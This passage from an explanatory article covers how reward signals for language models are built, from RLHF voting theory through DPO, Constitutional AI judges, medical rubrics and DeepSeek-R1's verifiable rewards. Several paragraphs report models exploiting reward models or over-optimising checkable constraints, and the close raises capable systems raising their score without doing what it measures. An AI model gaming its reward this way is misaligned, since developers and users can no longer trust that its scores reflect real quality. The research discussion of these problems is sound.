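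The three people who prefer A could also make A win by lying. If they claimed to rank A over C over B, A would win 6 comparisons, C 5 and B 4. Contractors paid by the hour have little reason to do this, but users who rate a public chatbot might. "Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF" discusses work in which about 10% of evaluators had to coordinate to change a model's output substantially.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tells the same example with colours and finds the winner counterintuitive. B has something to be said for it, though: it is everyone's first or second choice, while two people rank A last. Which answer gives the group more utility depends on how much people care. Both of these cases fit the rankings:

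| | Three people's utilities | Two people's utilities | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A 1, B 0.9, C 0 | B 1, C 0.5, A 0 | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| Case 2 | A 1, B 0.1, C 0 | B 1, C 0.9, A 0.8 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

If people always pick the answer they prefer, both cases produce the same labels.

### An eighteenth-century voting rule

The Borda count, a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in eighteenth-century France, ranks options by their total wins over all rivals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the usual way of fitting a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

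They also showed that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. It replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's percentile in that person's own ranking of all the answers, then averages these percentiles across people. The formula therefore compares utilities between people, as Harsanyi's sum requires, but it does so by default, counting a move up one place the same for someone who hardly cares as for someone whose livelihood depends on it.

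The paper illustrates this with an assistant that helps school students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their labels makes the assistant mention it less. This slightly improves the answers for most users, but others lose advice they need to afford college.

Pooling does not cause this harm if disagreement affects every answer alike. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under some mild conditions, the fitted ranking matches average utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The grant example breaks this assumption because opinions differ much more about the grant than about other content. The researchers also proved that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from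 comparisons, no matter how many it has. The two cases in the table illustrate this.

### Keeping the spread of opinion

One response is to have the reward model represent disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that give each answer a range of possible scores. One version outputs an average and a spread, and its formula is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with the correlation set to zero. This in effect restores the unequal spreads that Case V and the Bradley–Terry model left out. Another version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

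They tested the models on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without telling the models which were which. The test also included prompts designed to trick an assistant into a harmful answer. The results for the version with evenly spaced scores were:

| Reward model | Scores the harmful answer higher | Identifies the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52% | 73% |
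| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 4% | 50% |
| Ordinary, both kinds of label | 25% | 68% |
| With a range of scores, both kinds | 32% | 66% |
| The same, judged by the low end of the range | 13% | 66% |

The improvement came from judging each answer by the 1st percentile of its score distribution, not from the range alone. An answer that is very helpful by one standard but harmful by the other then scores badly. The models' results also showed that the data were mixed. The answers themselves explained 63% of the variation for helpfulness labels and 53% for harmlessness labels, but only 41% for the two combined.

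This experiment mixed two sets of instructions, so it is weaker evidence about people with different values. Judging by the low end also gives a near-veto to whoever dislikes an answer most. This helps block instructions for a crime, but it could equally suppress an answer that a small group finds offensive and everyone else needs.

### Choosing the voting rule on purpose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer et al., 2024) proposes using social choice theory, the field that grew out of Arrow's work, to decide who gives feedback, in what form, and how developers combine it. It calls for a research programme and does not recommend one rule for every system.

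Even if each labeller ranks answers consistently, a majority may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no single reward can fit that cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* reports that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of labellers grows. This cannot hold for a small, fixed set of answers. If labellers rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as more labellers are added, and it approaches certainty only if the number of answers also grows. Real labellers don't rank at random, since most people prefer a clear answer to a garbled one.

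A rule called maximal lotteries handles cycles by choosing among answers at random. It sets the probabilities so that no answer would win more than half of its comparisons against answers drawn this way. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same margin, each answer has a one-third chance of being chosen. In the five-person example the rule always picks A, so two people get the answer they like least. Nash learning from human feedback, a method by Rémi Munos and colleagues, applies the same idea to language models while keeping the trained model close to its starting point.

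Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare such methods by their distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assume that every user has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer and chooses by a personal Bradley–Terry model. In this model, the gap between two scores is $k$ times the gap in utility, where $k$ measures how consistently people choose. Under this model, people choose less consistently when two answers are closer in utility, so their comparisons contain some information about strength of preference.

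A version of the grant example shows how the loss arises. Suppose $k$ is 5 and 30 of 100 students need the grant.

1. For these 30, an answer about the grant is worth 1 and an answer about something else 0. They choose the grant answer 99% of the time.
2. For the other 70, the grant answer is worth 0 and the other answer 0.2. They choose the other answer 73% of the time.
3. Overall, the other answer wins 51% of comparisons, so the reward model ranks it first.
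4. The average utility is 0.14 for the winner and 0.30 for the grant answer.

The loss arises because someone who cares five times as much can't choose five times as consistently. The 30 students' choices are already close to 100% consistent.

Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user supplies only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about $k/2$, or 2.5 when $k$ is 5. Nash learning achieves this minimum, with or without a requirement to stay close to the starting model. Without that requirement, RLHF's distortion is at least about $k$, and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) proves an upper bound for the Borda count that is also close to $k$. With the requirement, RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $k$, and has no upper limit for some ways of choosing which pairs people compare.

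These are worst cases for a single prompt with unlimited data. They show that pooled RLHF is not guaranteed in general to satisfy users on average, but they don't measure how much satisfaction is lost with any actual assistant. Even when average satisfaction is high, some groups of users can be badly served.

Other researchers have tried to repair the reward model itself. An unrestricted Bradley–Terry fit ranks one answer above another if everybody prefers it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) found that this can fail when the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains the proof, which uses two almost identical answers that the fit ranks in the wrong order. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers an algorithm with fewer such failures. Near-copies of an answer can also distort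 the count of wins, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites work that corrects this by giving comparisons different weights.

### Separate models for separate groups

If people want different things, a developer could train a reward model for each group. Ouyang and colleagues suggested training models that can adapt to the preferences of particular groups. MaxMin-RLHF, one of the methods listed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), learns several rewards and trains one policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group.

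The developer first has to find the groups, and anonymous comparisons between two answers are not enough to identify them. Suppose half the labellers in one population rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A. In a second population, half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, yet the natural compromise is B in the first and A in the second. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers need rankings of three or more answers to identify such hidden types. Recording who gave each label would also help, provided that each person judges enough pairs.

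Separate models also leave some disputes unsettled. One user's preference for short answers affects nobody else, but an assistant that writes propaganda for one group affects the people who read it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to decide which groups to represent and how people can opt out.

### A standard instead of an average

A developer can also reject the comparison with an election. Stiennon and colleagues defined their task as producing good summaries "according to our judgments", and hired labellers because they had no time to compare enough summaries themselves. Under that definition, a labeller who departed from the researchers' standard was making a mistake, so it was reasonable to treat the difference as noise. Similarly, a hospital whose assistant must follow its treatment guidelines does not need to average its patients' opinions.

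This defence works best when the developer publishes the standard and admits whose it is. Ouyang and colleagues partly did this when they said they had aligned their models to a specific group, without claiming it was the right group. The 2018 claim that reward modelling is neutral between ethical outlooks is harder to defend once several people's labels go into one score. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it. Lambert and colleagues hold the organisation that builds the application responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

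A written standard leaves borderline cases to the labellers, so their number and background still matter. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text affects that group disproportionately. The law prevented them from selecting contractors by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for.

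## What is left of human judgement when models and tests supply the reward?

People's comparisons are slow to collect, and nobody can read tens of thousands of them and say what standard they add up to. Since 2022 researchers have found substitutes for several parts of the procedure, and each leaves people a different job:

| Substitute | What goes in | Source of the number | What people still decide |
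|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | Comparisons | The change in an answer's probability during training | Which answer is better |
| AI judge | Written principles and pairs of answers | A model's choices, which train a reward model | What to write in the principles |
| Rubric | A list of criteria for each prompt | Points for the criteria an answer meets | What earns points, and how many |
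| Verifiable reward | Known answers or tests | A program's check | Which problems, answers and tests to use |

Developers can combine these methods, and sometimes a model does the job in the last column too.

### The language model as its own reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with the rescaling factor written out as $Z(x)$:

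$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\rho(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

1. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$.
2. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so it is very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, and it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's.
3. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference. Putting it into the reward model's loss gives

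$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

The formula now contains only the language model and its starting version, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons. An answer's score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied its probability. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the chosen answer's probability and halved the rejected one's, the scores differ by 0.14. The model then in effect predicts that 53% of labellers would prefer the chosen answer. For that prediction to reach 75%, training would have to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 59,049, as in RLHF.

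In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimisation (DPO) did at least as well as RLHF with PPO at controlling the sentiment of a text, summarising and answering single requests. It is also much simpler to run, because the model doesn't have to write new answers during training. The labeller's job stays the same, and the method still assumes that one score per answer explains people's choices, so it handles circular choices and divided groups no better than a separate reward model.

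### A model in the labeller's place

In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept the reward model but replaced the people who compared answers for harmlessness. Its researchers wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Training then went as follows:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It criticised each of its answers in the light of a principle and rewrote it, and a second model learned to imitate the rewritten answers.
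2. The second model wrote two answers to each prompt.
3. A judge model received the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and a randomly drawn principle. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to A and B, perhaps 70% and 30%, as the label.
4. A reward model learned from 182,831 of these comparisons, together with 135,296 comparisons for helpfulness by people. Reinforcement learning then proceeded as usual.

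Unlike a labeller's "chosen" or "rejected", such a label shows how strongly the judge preferred one answer. But when the judge wrote out its reasoning first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and training on them produced extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, no label could then imply a gap of more than 0.41 between the two answers' scores. The researchers' choice of limits thus partly determined the strength of preference in these labels.

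Crowdworkers found the resulting models more harmless than a model trained on people's harmlessness comparisons. Some of the AI judge's advantage may come from a change in Anthropic's instructions to workers. For the older comparisons, Anthropic asked only for the more harmless answer, and workers often chose evasive ones. In the new test, it told them to prefer an answer that explained its objections if both were equally harmless.

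Written principles are easier to inspect and revise than a large set of labels. With too much training, Anthropic's models became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The company's researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help, and they didn't have to collect new labels from people. But when a principle mentions an ethical person, the judge model still has to decide what counts as ethical in each case, and it learned how to use that word from text written by people. The researchers admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and say that a larger group of stakeholders should revise them.

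*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) combined an AI judge with direct preference optimisation. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. An answer rated 2 for truthfulness but 5, 5 and 4 for the other qualities therefore ties with one rated 4 for everything, so being helpful can make up for being untruthful. A model labelled the roughly 270,000 pairs for the smallest Tülu 3 model, but people chose the four qualities and weighted them equally.

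### Marking a medical answer

A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a small language model on medical and scientific questions. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting the acidity too fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq at first.

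A judge model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of a criterion, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

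Hypothetical Answer A recommends 150 mEq and explains that correcting everything at once would be risky, but shows no calculation. Answer B goes through the patient's values, applies the formula and warns about overcorrection, then recommends the full 780 mEq anyway.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
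| Explains why the first dose is only partial | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Shows the calculation, then the adjusted dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Avoids ignoring the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Total | 5.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Reward | | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Answer B gets the higher reward, although its dose is more than five times the recommended one. Any weight above 1.3 for the correct dose would put answer A ahead. The rubric divides the judgement into parts readers can inspect, but somebody still has to decide how much a safe dose should count compared with a correct formula. The designer of the self-driving taxi similarly had to weigh safety against punctuality.

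Other ways of combining the criteria involve different judgements. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which applies rubrics to questions about images, cancels an answer's other credit if the judge confirms that it makes a listed mistake. A listed mistake therefore outweighs anything the answer does well, and answer B would lose its other credit if the rubric listed the full dose as a mistake. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test for Chinese medical models, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that falls below a threshold of 10, which its designers set with physicians' help.

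The weights can decide a single case, as they do for the two bicarbonate answers, but they made little difference on average when Gunjal and colleagues tested their models on HealthBench. This benchmark is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by 262 physicians. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. Models trained with rubrics that had no importance labels scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for those trained with full rubrics. The best method overall gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score from 1 to 10, without adding up weights.

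The origin of the rubric mattered more:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall score | 23.9% |
| Judge's overall score, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A model could write rubrics about as good as people's, but only when given a reference answer that stood in for an expert. Rubrics it wrote without one did only 0.3 percentage points better than comparing each answer with a reference directly, a difference Gunjal and colleagues call significant. Compared with training on the judge's overall score, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, but only by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. HealthBench itself uses rubrics to score answers, which may favour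 models trained with rubrics.

A rubric also relies on the judge to recognise whether an answer meets each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the resulting reward as a proxy for quality. Its formula, like the one above, gives credit for faults an answer avoids. With the weights in the bicarbonate example, a blank page would score 0.17 because it ignores no risks, if the judge took the criterion literally. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a program checks criteria that have a definite target, such as a dose of 150 mEq, and the model judges only the rest. Several models draft the criteria and a further step merges them, so people don't have to write the list either.

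### Checking against a known answer

Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with one criterion that a program can check. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. Their prompts, about 30,000 in all, were either mathematics problems with known answers or instructions with constraints that a program could check. The smallest model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%, while its average over all tests rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. Adding an ordinary reward model's score to the check made the results noisier and did not improve them.

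The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such checks much more heavily. Its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that went straight from predicting text to reinforcement learning, without first imitating worked solutions written by people. Half of the reward was for a correct answer, which a program compared with the known result or ran against test cases. The other half was for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. DeepSeek used no reward model for these problems because it had found that, in large-scale training, the model being trained comes to exploit the reward model's errors.

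The training algorithm compares the model's different answers to a question with each other. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, all in the right format, and 4 are correct.

1. Counting a correct answer as 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43.
2. A correct answer is 0.75 above the average. Dividing by the standard deviation gives +1.73.
3. A wrong answer is 0.25 below the average, which gives −0.58.
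4. Training makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to these figures.

If all 16 answers to a question are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because no answer is better than another. R1-Zero's accuracy on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

Verifiable rewards return to the approach of BOXES and TD-Gammon, in which the task supplied the signal. But a known answer doesn't define success as completely as the rules of backgammon do. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, because the check gave clear and garbled solutions the same reward if both reached the right answer. DeepSeek later added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek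 kept it because people preferred the result.

A test suite covers only the cases its writer thought of, and models can game even simple checks. Lambert and colleagues document a model that over-optimised for the checkable constraints in its prompts. Whoever chooses what to check also determines what a model practises. DeepSeek concedes that dependable checks are hard to build for tasks such as writing.

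### What developers combine

*DeepSeek-R1* also describes how DeepSeek trained the main R1 model on several kinds of reward. The model first learned from thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then from verifiable rewards. In the last stage, rules supplied the reward for mathematics, programming and logic over 1,700 training steps. DeepSeek used reward models for general requests only in the final 400 steps, because longer training on them could lead the model to exploit them.

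DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 comparisons made by another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order because a judge may favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear average difference and balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected answers. Discarding close calls removes noise, but also the cases where people would be most likely to disagree. DeepSeek trained a second reward model, for safety, on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer marked safe or unsafe according to written guidelines.

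The final stage raised R1's score on Arena-Hard, a test in which a model judges answers to general requests, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its AIME score rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Preference rewards evidently still did something that checks could not. But DeepSeek used Arena-Hard's prompt format to produce its preference comparisons, so the test probably overstates the improvement people would notice.

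Research in 2026 has continued to mix rewards. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), one project found that verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones worked better together than either did alone. Other researchers use rubrics to penalise faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right mathematical result. *V-Rubrics* blends the two kinds of reward for the same answer:

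$$R = \alpha R_{\text{answer}} + (1 - \alpha) R_{\text{rubric}}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.5, a correct answer that earns 40% of the rubric's points scores 0.7, and a wrong answer that earns all of them scores 0.5. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, the wrong answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. Choosing $\alpha$ is therefore another decision about how much to value one good quality relative to another.

These papers show what researchers are trying, which may differ from what companies use in their assistants. Lambert and colleagues noted in November 2024 that none of the 50 highest-ranked models on the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had released its post-training data. The leaderboard ranks models by the votes of people who compare two models' answers and pick one, so a developer can train a model without any human comparisons and still have it ranked by human votes. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew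 in 2025 shows that human ratings were still used in training too.

### Rewards from consequences

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who had both worked on "Reward is enough", went further in their 2025 paper "Welcome to the Era of Experience". As Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) summarises it, AI should learn from its own interactions rather than solely from human data. Agents would act over long periods instead of answering isolated requests. Their rewards would come from the effects of their actions rather than from "human prejudgement", a person's verdict on an answer before anyone has acted on it. A health assistant, for example, could receive a reward if its user slept better.

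Silver and Sutton argue that relying on human judgement limits what a system can learn, because raters cannot reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. TD-Gammon supports their argument because some of the best players adopted its opening moves. Physics World reports that Silver made a similar case at the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, where he said that existing human knowledge doesn't answer the question of how AI "can learn for itself to solve problems".

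They also write that RLHF "side-stepped the need for value functions" by relying on human experts, in a passage quoted in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. A doctor who compares two answers about bicarbonate in effect predicts what would happen to the patient. A reward based on the patient's later blood values would not need this prediction, and it could penalise the full dose that the rubric failed to stop. But the system could learn to avoid that dose only if somebody received it or developers had a simulation accurate enough to replace the patient, whereas a doctor's prejudgement can prevent the harm.

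People would also have to choose which consequences to measure. Silver and Sutton suggest that a user could state a broad goal, such as getting fitter, and that the system could combine measurements such as heart rate and sleep into a reward, then adjust the combination according to the user's feedback. This again puts different goods on a single scale and relies on the user's judgement. Sleep may also improve for reasons unrelated to the system, or because the system recommended sedatives that the user would be better off without.

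The post on the unsolved alignment problem accepts that powerful future systems may learn in roughly the way Silver and Sutton describe, but it strongly rejects their suggestion that they already know, at least in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about human welfare. The objection concerns systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part than it did in OpenAI's reasoning model o3, so success with today's assistants would not answer it. A more capable system could find more ways to raise its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

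*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal essay, agrees with Silver and Sutton that AI needs signals from what actually happened, but objects that they leave out learning from other people through language. A patient who says a treatment helped them sleep but left them confused all day gives a doctor a reason to change it. A reward based only on hours of sleep would count the treatment as a success.
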